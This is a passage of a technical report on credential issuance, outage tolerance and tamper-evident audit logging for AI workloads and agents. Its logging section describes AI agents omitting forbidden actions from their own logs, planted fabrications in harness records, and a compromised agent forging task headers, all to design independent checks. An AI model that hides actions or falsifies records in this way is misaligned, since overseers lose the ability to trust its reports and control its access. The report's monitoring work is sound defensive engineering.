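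One-second batches would probably be enough for 10,000 workloads. They reduce the load to one signature a second, from between five and six, and add almost no delay. The operator should also close each batch after a fixed time instead of at a fixed size, because a batch of 4,096 could take hours to fill when few workloads are running.

### Merkle Tree Certificates

The most advanced use of batch signing is for websites. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes a certificate format designed around large post-quantum signatures. Browsers commonly require a website's certificate to come with the issuer's signature and signatures from at least two public logs. Those three signatures would take 7,260 bytes with ML-DSA-44 and 9,927 bytes with the stronger ML-DSA-65.

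In the proposed format, the issuer adds each certificate's contents to its own log, a growing Merkle tree, and signs sections of the tree. Other organisations check that the issuer only ever adds entries, and sign the same sections. A website can present its certificate in two forms. A standalone certificate contains a Merkle proof and these signatures, so a browser with no recent information about the tree can check it. A landmark-relative certificate contains only the proof, so the browser must already have downloaded the root of a suitable section. The issuer marks out these sections, called "landmarks", at regular intervals. Slides for an IETF meeting describe the landmark form as optional, delayed and not usable by everyone.

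Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, is testing the format with Google's Chrome team. Valenta's *MTC experiment early results* covers about 1,000 sites and half the users of a Chrome test version in March 2026. The certificates lasted seven days, and new landmarks came out every hour.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Largest proof | 512 bytes (700 to 800 expected for the whole web) |
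| Landmark data stored by each browser | About 10 KB |
| Median time to set up a connection | 105 milliseconds, against 116 with ordinary certificates |
| Time at the slow end (90th percentile) | 348 milliseconds, against 380 |

Browsers generally had no trouble keeping their landmarks up to date. The trial covered only landmark-relative certificates, each backed by an ordinary certificate chain with conventional signatures. It is therefore good evidence that browsers can use the landmark form, but it didn't test the standalone form or post-quantum signatures. Valenta expects the speed advantage to grow with post-quantum signatures, which is plausible given their size.

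Hourly landmarks would be too slow for the running example. A new one-hour credential would wait 30 minutes on average for the next landmark, and by then the workload would already be replacing it. Inside a data centre, the operator could send a new root to every receiving service each minute. Storing the sixty roots for an hour would take less than 2 KB. But a service that missed a root would reject the credentials under it unless the workloads could fall back on signed ones.

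The format is still a working draft. The July 2026 version expires in January 2027 unless a newer one replaces it. In April 2026, Gray, Westerbaan and colleagues began a separate draft on possible deployments, *Merkle Tree Certificates Deployment Use Cases*. Its abstract was still a placeholder then.

### What a thief gets from a stored batch

An attacker who breaks into one workload gains no extra access from batch signing. The proof contains only hashes of the other workloads' credentials, and the attacker can't use a hash to make a request.

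Batch issuance gives the thief much more. Suppose a workload stores k credentials for consecutive periods, each with lifetime T, and keeps their private keys in the same place. A thief who copies everything at the start has access for

k × T.

A thief who steals a fresh batch of 24 one-hour credentials can use them for a full day. If a batch holds k credentials that each last for time T, and the workload gets a new batch whenever a fraction f of the old one has run out, the stolen credentials remain usable for kT(1 − f/2) on average. This is the formula for a single stolen credential, with the length of the batch, kT, in place of the credential's lifetime. Replacing a 24-hour batch halfway through gives an average of 18 hours, the same as replacing a single 24-hour credential halfway through.

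For cars, the worst case is three years, because 3,120 certificates, with 20 valid each week, last 156 weeks. Brecht and colleagues assume that cars keep their keys in secure hardware, and their paper does not cover the security of the car's own computer.

A batch is still better than one long-lived credential when a thief finds only one credential from the batch, for example in an old log. Hourly credentials can also have separate scopes or spending limits. To cap hourly spending, the receiving service must enforce each credential's start time as well as its expiry. Otherwise a thief with 24 credentials, each good for $200 of AI use, could spend $4,800 immediately.

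### Ways to restore the short window

Three measures can reduce what a thief gains from a stored batch, and they make different demands on the network.

| Measure | What a thief can do with a copy of the whole batch | What must get through the network |
|---|---|---|
| None | Use it for up to kT | A new batch before the old one runs out |
| Keys that can't leave hardware | Nothing from another machine | A new batch before the old one runs out |
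| Activation values | Use only the periods already activated | A short message to each workload every period |
| Revocation of the whole series | Use it until receiving services learn of the revocation | An updated list to every receiving service |

If the credentials are sender-constrained, keeping their keys in a security chip makes a stolen batch useless on other machines. As with a single credential, an attacker who controls the workload can still use the keys on the original machine. The chip needs no connection to the issuer, so the workload can still keep working while the link is down, which is the main benefit of a batch.

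Activation values prevent a workload from using a credential before the issuer allows it. In butterfly keys, cᵢ could serve as the activation value, because the car can't compute the private key for certificate i without it. Brecht and colleagues send cᵢ along with the certificate, so a car's stored files contain all it needs to compute the key. If the issuer instead released each cᵢ shortly before its certificate's period began, a thief couldn't use the later certificates until then. Some other vehicle designs use activation values in this way.

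In the running example, each value would take about 32 bytes, so the values for all 10,000 workloads would total about 320 KB an hour. If the issuer released each value 30 minutes early, a thief who copied everything at that moment would have at most 90 minutes of access. But a thief who can also read later releases can keep access until the operator notices and the issuer stops releasing values for that workload.

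A tree can make the release much smaller. The issuer starts with one random value, derives two more from it by hashing, and repeats this with each new value until every workload has its own value, which unlocks its cᵢ. Publishing the top value activates every workload. To leave out one workload of 10,000, the issuer publishes at most 14 values (about 450 bytes) from the branches that don't lead to it. The other workloads can compute their own values from these.

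The messages that release activation values are small and need to travel in only one direction, and the issuer can sign all the credentials in advance. But a workload that misses a release loses access when its current credential expires, just as it would after a failed renewal. Using activation values therefore removes much of the network independence that a batch is supposed to provide.

Revoking the whole series requires no connection to the workload, but the receiving services have to get the revocation list. Brecht and colleagues note that frequent renewal would make such lists unnecessary, because the issuer could refuse to renew a misbehaving car's credentials, but they doubt that cars would be connected often enough. They want cars to pass the list to one another as they drive by. In a simulation they cite, one roadside transmitter was enough to cover Zurich within a few hours.

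A few hundred receiving services in a data centre could get the list much faster, but they would still accept the stolen batch until somebody noticed the theft. Activation values limit a thief who has only a copy of the batch, even if nobody notices. For a workload that has to keep working through long outages, hardware-held keys combined with series revocation are probably best. The hardware prevents the thief from using the batch elsewhere, and the operator can revoke the series if the attacker still controls the machine.

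## Keeping credentials fresh over an intermittent link

A workload can renew a short-lived credential only while it can reach the issuer. If the link stays down until the credential expires, the legitimate workload loses access, as does anyone who stole the credential. This matters most when the workload and the service it calls are at the same site but the issuer is elsewhere. If the service is also across the broken link, the workload can't reach it even with a valid credential.

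### Renewal load and tolerated outage

Suppose N workloads each replace their credential after a fraction f of its lifetime T. The issuer then has to sign

N / (fT)

credentials per unit of time. In the running example, that is 10,000 every 30 minutes, or about 5.6 a second.

When the link fails, a workload that was about to renew has the least time left, (1 − f)T, or 30 minutes, while one that has just renewed has the full hour. Lockouts therefore begin after 30 minutes and continue at about 333 workloads a minute. After 45 minutes, 5,000 workloads have lost access, and after an hour all 10,000 have.

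Call the tolerated outage X and the time between renewals r. The lifetime is then X + r, and the average exposure window from the earlier formula, T(1 − f/2), becomes

X + r/2.

A thief who copies a workload's current credential can use it, on average, for longer than the longest outage the operator can tolerate. Renewing more often reduces only the time beyond that outage length, and it increases the load on the issuer.

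| Lifetime | Renewed after | Signatures a second for 10,000 workloads | Tolerated outage | Average exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 minutes | 5 minutes | 33 | 30 minutes | 32.5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 5.6 | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 1 hour | 6 minutes | 28 | 54 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 0.23 | 12 hours | 18 hours |
| 48 hours | 12 hours | 0.23 | 36 hours | 42 hours |

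SPIRE supports the arrangement in the last row with a setting called the "availability target". According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*, the SPIRE agent renews each certificate when its remaining life falls to this target. The target must be at least 24 hours and at least 12 hours shorter than the certificate's lifetime, so it can't be used with one-hour credentials. A 48-hour certificate also needs a signing key that lasts longer than SPIRE's 24-hour default, because receiving services reject a certificate once its issuer's certificate has expired.

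The setting doesn't apply to JWTs, which SPIRE signs only when a workload asks for them. A workload that relies on these five-minute tokens loses access within minutes of losing contact with the issuer, even if its certificate is valid for another day.

*Delegated Credentials for TLS and DTLS* (Barnes, Iyengar et al., RFC 9345) warns of the same problem for websites. A shorter certificate lifetime leaves less time for renewal, so an outage at the issuer is more likely to take the website down. The paper doesn't estimate how often this happens.

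### What the servers cost

A single modern processor core can easily produce 5.6 signatures a second. Yet SPIFFE's *Scaling SPIRE* suggests four servers, each with 16 processor cores and 16 GB of memory, for 10,000 workloads on up to 1,000 nodes. For 5,000 nodes, it suggests eight servers.

Much of the SPIRE server's work comes from checks that happen whether or not a credential is due for renewal. Every agent contacts the server every five seconds to stay up to date, and each contact requires fairly resource-intensive authorization checks against the server's database. If the 10,000 workloads run on 200 nodes, the server handles 40 contacts a second, about seven times the rate of signatures. With 5,000 nodes, it handles 1,000 a second. Lengthening credential lifetimes will therefore probably save less hardware than an operator hopes.

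SPIFFE derived these figures in a test environment and presents them only as order-of-magnitude estimates. They exclude network bandwidth, database queries and staff time.

### Reconnection surges

After an outage of more than an hour, all 10,000 workloads need a new credential as soon as the link returns. If they all retried constantly, they could overload the issuer.

SPIRE agents avoid this with exponential back-off. After a first failure, an agent waits five seconds before it tries again. It multiplies the wait by 1.5 after each further failure, up to a maximum of four minutes, which it reaches after nine or ten minutes. Each wait also varies randomly by 10%, so agents that lost the link together gradually start retrying at different times. After several hours, their attempts should be spread over the whole four-minute cycle. When the link returns, the 10,000 requests arrive at about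 42 a second, over seven times the usual load but far below SPIRE's limit of 500 a second from one address.

In exchange, a workload may stay locked out for up to four minutes after the link recovers. An operator can lower this maximum wait. At 30 seconds, requests would arrive at about 333 a second, which is still under the rate limit.

The more serious bottleneck may be SPIRE's limit on node attestation. An agent's own certificate also lasts an hour by default, so after a long outage each agent has to prove its node's identity again. The SPIFFE server reference gives a default limit of one attestation attempt a second from each network address. If all the site's traffic reaches the server from one address, 200 nodes need at least 200 seconds and 5,000 nodes need at least 83 minutes. An operator can switch this limit off or, if a load balancer is hiding the nodes' separate addresses, configure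 the server to accept those addresses from the load balancer. Recovery is harder for nodes that joined with a one-time join token, because an administrator has to create a new token for each.

The surge can also repeat. If all 10,000 workloads renew within four minutes, they will all be due again within the same four minutes half an hour later. Staggering renewals reduces these repeat surges. If each workload renewed at a random time between 24 and 36 minutes after issue, for example, the second surge would peak at about 14 requests a second instead of 42, and later ones would be lower still. However, some workloads would have only 24 minutes left on their credentials when a link failed.

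### Clock error

Expiry works only if the issuer and the receiving service roughly agree on the time. If a receiving service's clock is ten minutes fast, every credential expires ten minutes early there, and the longest outage that the running example can tolerate falls from 30 minutes to 20. If the clock is more than 30 minutes fast, the service rejects some credentials even while the link is up, because workloads replace them only when 30 minutes remain. A slow clock gives a thief more time to use a stolen credential, and it can also make the service reject a new credential whose start time still appears to be in the future.

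Ordinary clock drift is too small to matter here. APNIC Labs' *What's the Time?* puts the drift of a quartz clock at less than half a second a day if its temperature is fairly stable. The clock at a site cut off for 30 days would drift by less than 15 seconds.

Wrongly set clocks are a bigger problem. *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer, Stark and colleagues, 2017) covers over 300 million certificate errors in Chrome. Sheffer and colleagues report in RFC 8739 that wrong clocks on users' devices were one of the main causes. In 6.7% of the clock-related reports, the device was more than 24 hours behind, and about 95% of those devices were within six or seven days of the correct time. Backdating a certificate's start by five days would cover 97.3% of devices with wrong clocks, and backdating it by seven days would cover 99.6%.

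These were mostly people's own computers and phones, and servers should keep much more accurate time. For a one-hour workload credential, backdating by five minutes is probably enough. Backdating gives a thief no extra time to use the credential, because the expiry doesn't change. A site that is often cut off also needs its own time server, since most machines otherwise set their clocks over the network. The operator has to protect that server, because an attacker who turns the clocks back can make expired credentials work again.

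### A trust bundle that changes during an outage

A site that loses its link also stops receiving changes to the trust bundle. If the central issuer replaces its signing key during the outage, services at the site won't have the new public key when the link returns, so they will reject every credential signed with the new signing key. SPIRE agents may also be unable to fetch the updated bundle, because they use their stored bundle to verify the server and will refuse to connect if it is too old.

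By default, SPIRE leaves the recovery to an administrator. An operator can instead let agents fetch a new bundle from a source chosen in advance, such as a file or a web address. After an agent sees a server it doesn't trust, it waits ten minutes by default before fetching the bundle, and cancels the recovery if it reaches a trusted server in that time. According to SPIFFE, a longer delay avoids needless recovery if someone is trying to impersonate the server, but it also postpones the return of service. If the link is up for only an hour, the default delay uses ten minutes of it.

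An attacker who can place a fake server on the link at this moment could get the agents to accept the attacker's keys. SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026) therefore proposes that servers, as well as nodes, prove their identity with a security chip called a TPM. An agent would accept a new bundle only if evidence from the server's TPM supported it, so nobody would have to copy bundle files to each node after an outage.

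It is better to avoid losing trust at all. The issuer can publish each new public key before it starts signing with it, and keep the old one in the bundle until every credential signed with the old key has expired. The advance notice has to be longer than the longest expected outage. With SPIRE's 24-hour signing keys, a site disconnected for two days could miss a key's entire lifetime. For X.509 credentials, but not JWTs, the operator can instead divide the issuer into a root and an intermediate, as described earlier, so that the bundle contains only the root's key, which rarely changes.

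Neither method helps if an intruder steals the central signing key. Even after the operator removes the key's public half from the bundle, services at the disconnected site will continue to accept forged credentials until the new bundle arrives.

### A site connected for one hour in 24

Suppose all 10,000 workloads and the services they call are at a remote site whose link to the central issuer is up only from midnight to 1 a.m. Each outage normally lasts 23 hours, or 47 hours if the link fails to come up one night.

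The one-hour credentials in the running example would all expire by 2 a.m., and the workloads would have no access for the next 22 hours. The operator has at least four alternatives. Two are familiar. Each workload can hold one credential that lasts 48 hours, or it can store a batch of 48 one-hour credentials and use them in turn.

The third is a local issuer. The central authority signs an intermediate certificate for an issuer at the site, which then signs one-hour credentials without using the link. SPIFFE calls this nested SPIRE and notes that the lower servers continue to operate when the top ones are down. This works only until the intermediate certificate expires. A 24-hour certificate issued at midnight would expire just as the link came back, so suppose the site's certificate lasts seven days.

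The fourth option is delegated credentials. In the scheme that Barnes and colleagues specify, the owner of an ordinary certificate uses its private key to sign a small statement that contains another public key and an expiry time. A server in a less secure place can then prove the owner's identity with the matching private key, so the owner never has to send the certificate's private key there. By default, the statement may last at most seven days, and it must not outlast the certificate. Receiving programs check both limits. Because the signature also covers the whole certificate, nobody can attach the statement to a different one. At the remote site, each workload would hold a delegated credential, and the operator would keep the certificates' private keys at headquarters.

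The table assumes that the site renews everything each night.

| Method | Longest outage survived, counted from 1 a.m. | Worst exposure after theft | What the site must protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48-hour credential | 47 hours | 48 hours, as one workload | 10,000 private keys |
| Batch of 48 one-hour credentials | 47 hours | 48 hours for a whole batch, 1 hour for a single credential | 480,000 private keys |
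| Local issuer with a 7-day intermediate certificate | 6 days and 23 hours | 1 hour for a workload's credential; 7 days for the issuer's key, under any name it may sign | The issuer's signing key and its list of workloads |
| 7-day delegated credential | 6 days and 23 hours | 7 days, as one workload | 10,000 private keys |

A 47-hour lifetime barely covers one missed night. Credentials issued at midnight on Monday expire at midnight on Wednesday, exactly when the link returns, so some workloads would be locked out for a few minutes until their agents tried again. A 50-hour lifetime would be safer.

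Renewal timing can also leave a workload with a nearly expired certificate. By default, a SPIRE agent renews a 48-hour certificate after 24 hours, so one received at 12:58 a.m. is due for renewal at 12:58 a.m. the next day. If the agent tries a few minutes late, it will miss the link, and the certificate will have less than an hour left when the link next comes up. With an availability target of 36 hours, the renewal would already be overdue at midnight, so the agent would renew as soon as it reconnected.

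Batches put the most strain on the link. The central issuer would have to sign 480,000 credentials a night, which would take 16 minutes at SPIRE's limit of 500 a second. If each credential is one kilobyte, sending them all over a one-megabit-per-second link would take 64 minutes, slightly longer than the link is up. Activation values, which the issuer releases every hour to unlock the next credential, would not work at this site.

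A local issuer needs only one new certificate each night. It also lets staff at the site respond to a theft immediately by refusing the compromised workload's next renewal. With any of the other methods, the central issuer can't stop credentials it has already issued, and an order from headquarters to the site's services would have to wait until midnight. For a site with 10,000 workloads, the local issuer is probably the best choice.

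The weakness of nested SPIRE is the signing key held at each site. All the servers issue names in the same trust domain, so a thief who takes one site's key could impersonate workloads at every site, unless the operator has restricted what that site's intermediate may sign. One way to restrict it is to give the site its own trust domain, which other zones can accept through federation. The operator should also keep the key in hardware.

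Delegated credentials avoid this risk. A thief who steals one can impersonate that workload until the credential expires but can't create more. However, Barnes and colleagues designed them for website operators who depend on an outside certificate authority. An AI operator who already runs the issuer could give each workload a seven-day certificate and get nearly the same result. Delegated credentials would be more useful if a security chip at the site held each workload's certificate key and used it to sign a new delegated credential every hour. A copied credential would then work for at most an hour, and the workload could keep going until its certificate expired. Both ends of the connection would need software that supports delegated credentials, which work only with TLS 1.3 or later.

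A local issuer can also fail while the link is down. SPIFFE describes a safeguard that runs two independent SPIRE servers, each with its own keys and database. A program on each node, spire-ha-agent, combines their trust bundles and sends requests to whichever server responds. If one server is destroyed, the operator can rebuild it with new keys while the other handles requests. The program's documentation describes it as not ready for production, although SPIFFE reports that some sites already use it that way. In the basic set-up, both servers must be reachable when the program starts. SPIFFE also warns that an operator might run on one server for six months without noticing that the other has failed.

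Commercial suppliers are working on the same problem. Defakto's *Downtime Protection* describes a caching proxy between the agents and the issuer that keeps issuing credentials for existing workloads when the issuer is unavailable. The feature is in private preview.

### When a credential expires offline

Whichever method the operator picks, an outage may last longer than the credentials. The operator has to decide in advance what should happen then, because nobody at headquarters can send new instructions over a broken link.

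The safest choice is for the receiving service to reject the expired credential, which halts the job. Because the expiry time is known in advance, a training job can limit the loss by saving a checkpoint beforehand. An inference service that has already loaded its model may be able to keep answering local users and lose only the functions that need another zone. But anyone who can keep the link down until the credentials expire can stop work at the site.

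Another choice is to continue with reduced rights. NHIMG's *Why do zero trust controls struggle in disconnected environments?* suggests that a process may continue where stopping it could endanger people, while the system blocks administrative changes and movement into other systems. It recommends preparing narrow, time-limited permissions before the outage. When the link returns, sensitive workloads should repeat the full identity checks before regaining normal access. This is general advice without test results, but it is sensible.

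An operator can implement this with two credentials. The first lasts an hour and has the job's normal scope. The second lasts 48 hours and permits only what the job needs to survive an outage, such as reading one dataset and writing its own checkpoints. The receiving service needs no special rule for outages, because it checks the second credential like any other. A thief who steals both has the narrow permissions for two days, so this works only if those permissions are fairly harmless, which rules out reading a confidential dataset.

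The third choice, accepting credentials after they expire, is the worst for security. Suppose receiving services at the site allow an extra 24 hours whenever they can't reach the issuer. In the running example, each workload normally has about two valid credentials at a time. With the extension, the services would accept every credential issued in the 25 hours before the outage, or about 50 per workload. These include expired copies in logs, and an attacker who finds one only needs to cut the link to make it work again. If the operator needs credentials to last 25 hours, issuing a few that do is better than extending all of them.

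Whether a workload should stop or continue with reduced rights during an outage depends on what it can do. An AI agent that can change other systems should stop, because the operator can neither supervise it nor withdraw its access while the link is down. For a long training job that reads public data, continuing with reduced rights is probably worth the small risk.

### Revocation lists passed between nodes

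An operator can speed up revocation by letting machines pass the list to one another, as cars do in the vehicle system described earlier. *Cascadia* (Parij, Paudel and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI. It runs language models on ordinary office PCs. A central certificate authority admits each PC to the network, but the PCs distribute users' requests among themselves without going through the authority.

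When the authority revokes a PC's admission, it signs and publishes a new revocation list. Each PC that receives a new version compares it with the last one, closes its connections to any newly revoked machine and passes the list on. The signature prevents a PC from altering the list along the way. In three internal trials in April 2026, the list reached the whole network in 18 to 20 seconds, against a target of 60.

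At the remote site with the nightly link, only one machine would need to download the list, and the others could get it over the local network. But a revocation made at 2 a.m. would still have to wait 22 hours for the link. Parij and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. The PC that first receives a user's request rejects an answer from a revoked machine only if news of the revocation has already reached the PC. A revoked machine can therefore keep working with others that are cut off by the same broken link.

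The evidence for the speed is limited. Parij and colleagues tested their own system, whose networking software is closed source. They don't say how many PCs they used in the revocation trials, and their performance tests used at most four. A list passed between machines should still spread quickly in a larger network, because each machine that has it can send it to several others. However, the trials don't show how long it would take to reach 10,000 workloads.

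### Air-gapped sites and military operations

At an air-gapped site, such as the SL5 network described earlier, everything must arrive on physical media. Such a site practically requires a local issuer, because a courier could not deliver one-hour credentials in time.

The local issuer creates its key pair inside the site and writes a certificate request containing only the public key to a storage device. Staff carry the device to the central authority, which signs an intermediate certificate. They then bring the certificate back with the latest trust bundle and revocation list. The private key never leaves the site, so anyone who steals the device on the way cannot use it to sign anything. Staff should still treat the device as a possible carrier of malicious software.

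The signatures on these files show who made them but not whether they are the latest versions. An attacker who controls the delivery could supply last month's revocation list, which still has a valid signature. Each file therefore needs a version number and an expiry date, and the site should refuse any file older than the one it already has.

The list's expiry date is a trade-off between security and availability. If a courier comes weekly, the list must stay valid for at least a week, and perhaps two in case a delivery is late. The list needs to cover only longer-lived certificates, such as those of other issuers, because the local issuer can refuse to renew the workloads' one-hour credentials.

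*Building Identity Resilience for the Front Lines of Disruption* (Olden, 2025) describes the disrupted, disconnected, intermittent and low-bandwidth (DDIL) conditions that armed forces have long had to work in, such as on a submarine that stays underwater for long periods. Olden recommends having identity providers both on site and in the cloud, and switching between them as the connection comes and goes. Policy updates can arrive over the network or on a USB drive, and the site should check their signatures before using them. While disconnected, the site can restrict users to reading data.

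Olden's advice closely matches the combination of a local issuer and reduced rights. But his company, Strata Identity, works on this kind of software, and he gives no measurements or accounts of particular operations. He also writes mainly about people who sign in to applications. A storage server can't recognise a training job the way a submarine's crew can recognise a colleague whose credential has expired, so the rules for workloads must be set before the link goes down.

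## What is recorded at issuance and at each crossing

An operator who finds a dataset leak needs to know which workload read the data, how it got its credential and which rule allowed the request. No single machine holds all of this. The issuer has evidence about the workload's machine, the dataset service has evidence about the dataset, and neither has the other's evidence. Each service on the path therefore has to write its own record, with shared fields that let the operator join the records.

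### Five records for one request

In the earlier example, reader-17 got a token in the research zone at 10:00, exchanged it at 10:20 and used the new token to read proteins-v3. That should leave five records.

| Record | Written by | Time | Own identifier | Refers to | Other contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation result | SPIRE agent on the node | 09:59:59 | att-901 | None | Node 114, process, container image, selectors matched |
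| Credential issued | Research zone's issuer | 10:00:00 | r-5521 | att-901 | reader-17, owned by the protein team; audience: data-token-service; expires 11:00 |
| Token exchanged | Data zone's token service | 10:20:00 | d-8804 | r-5521 | reader-17; audience: dataset-service; scope: read:proteins-v3; source address; policy version; expires 10:25 |
| Gateway decision | Data zone's gateway | 10:20:01 | req-31 | d-8804 | Allowed; source address |
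| Action | Dataset service | 10:20:02 | act-77 | req-31, d-8804 | Read proteins-v3; 12 GB sent |

An investigator who starts from the read can follow d-8804 to the exchange, r-5521 to the issuer and att-901 to one process on one machine. They can also trace a compromised machine to every dataset its workloads read.

The tokens shown earlier had no unique identifiers because that field is optional, so the operator has to make sure both issuers include it. The exchanged token also doesn't contain its parent token's identifier. The token service handles both tokens, and if it doesn't record their identifiers, r-5521 and d-8804, together, an investigator can only guess the connection from names and times.

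Published requirements are less extensive than this. Kasselman and colleagues set a minimum for AI agents in a draft that the IETF's WIMSE group has since adopted under a new name. Their July 2026 version requires audit events to cover the agent, the person or system it acts for, the resource, the action and decision, the time, a correlation identifier, any risk assessment behind the decision, and any revocation and its cause. The list omits the credential's identifier and its parent. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that it also omits an action's arguments, such as an email's recipient. From December 2027 at the earliest, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but Zhao notes that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

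*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes recording prompts, approvals, delegations between agents, and permission changes as well as actions. Each record would contain an identifier for the whole task and another for the event that led to the recorded one. In the earlier example, an investigator could trace reader-17's read back through planner-4 to Alice's request. The task identifier can be sent in a request header or inside the signed token. The token is safer because a compromised agent could change a header to make its request look like part of someone else's task.

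### Tracing a workload through its renewals

The issuer in the running example writes 480,000 issuance records a day. At 1 KB each, that is 480 MB a day, or about 175 GB a year, which is cheap to store. Crossing records need far more space. If each of the 10,000 workloads sends one request a second, the gateway and the services behind it together write about 1.7 billion records a day, or 1.7 TB.

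Short-lived credentials make it harder to follow one workload through all these records. With a one-year key, an investigator could search every log for a single identifier. A workload in the example uses 48 credentials a day, so an intrusion as long as METR's three weeks would span 1,008. Each record therefore also needs a name that stays the same through renewals, ideally a separate one for each running copy of the workload.

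That name may belong to a process that no longer exists. An inference instance may have run for a few seconds, and its network address may now belong to another instance. By default, Kubernetes deletes its event records of pods starting and stopping after an hour. The issuer should therefore copy details of the process into the issuance record while the process is still running, including its pod, node, container image and owner, and the version of the registration entry it matched.

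The two zones also have to agree on how long to keep records. If the data zone keeps its logs for a year and the research zone deletes its own after 90 days, most of the token identifiers in the data zone's logs will have no matching record in the research zone.

### What platforms record by default

Operators have to turn on much of this logging themselves.

| System | Recorded by default | Left out by default |
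|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | No audit log until the operator supplies a policy, although some managed services do so | Requests to the cluster's central server |
| AWS CloudTrail | Management actions, including exchanges of outside tokens for AWS credentials, for 90 days | Reads and writes of individual storage objects |
| Google Cloud audit logs | Administrative changes | Reads of data in most services |
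| SPIRE server | Operating messages and errors | An audit log of requests to the server |
| SPIRE agent | Operating messages and errors | Which process received which certificate |

The cloud providers leave data reads out of their logs mainly because there are so many, but an investigator of a leak needs these records most. A Kubernetes audit log, once enabled, can show that the cluster issued a token for a particular pod, and recent versions of Kubernetes include the token's unique identifier. The log can't show where the pod used the token, because requests to outside services don't pass through the cluster's API server.

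Federation makes it harder to join the logs. When a pod trades its Kubernetes token for AWS credentials, CloudTrail records the token's subject, which is the service account. If 50 pods share that account, the operator has to work out which pod made the request from other clues, such as the source address and the time. Later actions in AWS are easier to trace because they are logged with the temporary credential's identifier.

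SPIRE's audit log has a similar gap. Because the server signs certificates in advance, its records identify the node and the registration entry but not the process. Several processes on the node may match that entry and receive the same certificate. The SPIRE agent identifies the process only in a debugging message, which the default settings hide.

### Records that the workload can't write

None of the five records in the example comes from reader-17 itself, whereas most agent software writes its own record. *Hearsay* (2026) examines sixteen agent frameworks, and in all of them the only writer of the record is the harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. People and AI models who read such records could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs out of ten, but even the best reader noticed only half of the changes that the researchers had made to the records.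 In another result from this work, which Zhao cites, a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none.

Zhao gives a short proof that signatures can't show that a log is complete. Suppose an agent sends two permitted emails and logs both. If it also sends a forbidden third email but doesn't log it, the log is identical and every signature is still valid, so no test of the log alone can detect the omission. A mail gateway outside the agent's control would have recorded the third email.

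The gateway and the dataset service give the operator this kind of independent check. If the dataset service has a record of a read and the gateway has no matching decision, either a caller inside the data zone bypassed the gateway or the gateway lost a record. Credentials forged with a stolen signing key never pass through the issuer, so they would appear in the gateway's log but not in the issuer's. The attestation result is probably the weakest of the five records, because an attacker who controls the node can falsify what the SPIRE agent writes.

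### Write-only storage, hash chains and Merkle logs

The operator also has to protect records after services write them. A good start is a separate store where services can add records but can't read or delete them, run by people who don't administer the workloads. An intruder who takes over the dataset service can then write false records, but can't remove the earlier ones that show how they got in.

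A hash chain makes changes to stored records detectable because each record includes a hash of the one before it, so changing a record breaks the link to the next. In Kodathala's gateway, each record also has a sequence number, and a checking tool reports whether the first fault is a missing number, a broken link or an altered record. But someone who controls the database can recalculate the whole chain, and someone who deletes the most recent records leaves a shorter chain that still passes. Kodathala therefore lets operators copy the latest hash to external storage that nobody can overwrite. If they do this every minute, an intruder can rewrite only about the last minute of records undetected.

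To check a chain, an auditor must read every record. An append-only Merkle log, which uses the hash tree described earlier, takes much less work to check. The running example produces about 175 million issuance records a year, and an inclusion proof for any of them contains at most 28 hashes, or 896 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that existing log entries have not been changed or removed. The auditor keeps yesterday's root, and the log supplies today's root and a few dozen hashes. The proof is valid if the auditor can recompute both roots from those hashes. A dishonest operator could still show different versions of the log to different auditors, so they should compare the roots they receive.

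Public certificate logs use this method, as does Rekor, a public log of software signatures. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues, 2026) uses Rekor to protect container images. A signing service makes a one-time key for each image, signs the image and registers the signature in the log. The receiving cluster rejects any image without an inclusion proof. An attacker who stole an authorised developer's account could still get a malicious image signed and accepted, but the signature would appear in the log, which the developer's organisation can monitor.

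New entries typically took about 12 minutes to appear in Rekor. That delay is fine for a software release, but a five-minute access token would expire before its proof was ready. A credential issuer would have to log such tokens in parallel and issue them without waiting for the proof, or run a faster log of its own.

These proofs are useful only if someone checks them, and checking can be difficult. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports that verification, configuration and command-line tools were among the most common sources of trouble in about 3,900 GitHub issues from five families of software-signing tools.

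### The cost of tamper-evident logging

An intruder with full control of a machine can alter any records the machine hasn't yet sent elsewhere. Some loggers guard against this by tagging each record with a secret key as soon as the event happens and then replacing the key. An intruder who gains control later can't recreate the earlier tags.

In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) measured how well such loggers work under heavy load. In seven stress tests, they recorded system calls, which are the requests programs make to the operating system. The table includes their own logger, Nitro.

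| Logger | Tamper-evident? | Share of log data lost across the tests |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit | No | 0% to 5% |
| eAudit with tags added | Yes | 10% to 52% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0% to 2% |

QuickLog2 also used between 15.9% and 895.1% as much processor time as the test programs themselves. Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better in the stress tests and 2 to 10 times better with ordinary programs. It lets each processor core tag its own records, and it times transfers out of memory so that the buffers don't overflow. Like the other software loggers, it can reveal that an intruder has altered or deleted records but can't prevent the tampering.

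A gateway that writes one record for each request produces far fewer records than a system-call logger, so it is unlikely to lose this much. Even so, operators should test their loggers at full load, since a dropped record can look like a request that never happened. They also have to decide whether the gateway should refuse requests when it can't write to the log, as it probably should for reads of confidential data.

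There is less evidence on how much overhead logging AI agents' actions adds. Kodathala's figure of at most 0.03 milliseconds per call covers the policy decision but not the logging. In *Authenticated Workflows*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) claim that checking a signed proof at each boundary takes less than a millisecond, though Rajagopalan works for MACAW, a security company. Fotiou and colleagues call their system's overhead negligible but give no measurements.

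### Logs at a disconnected site

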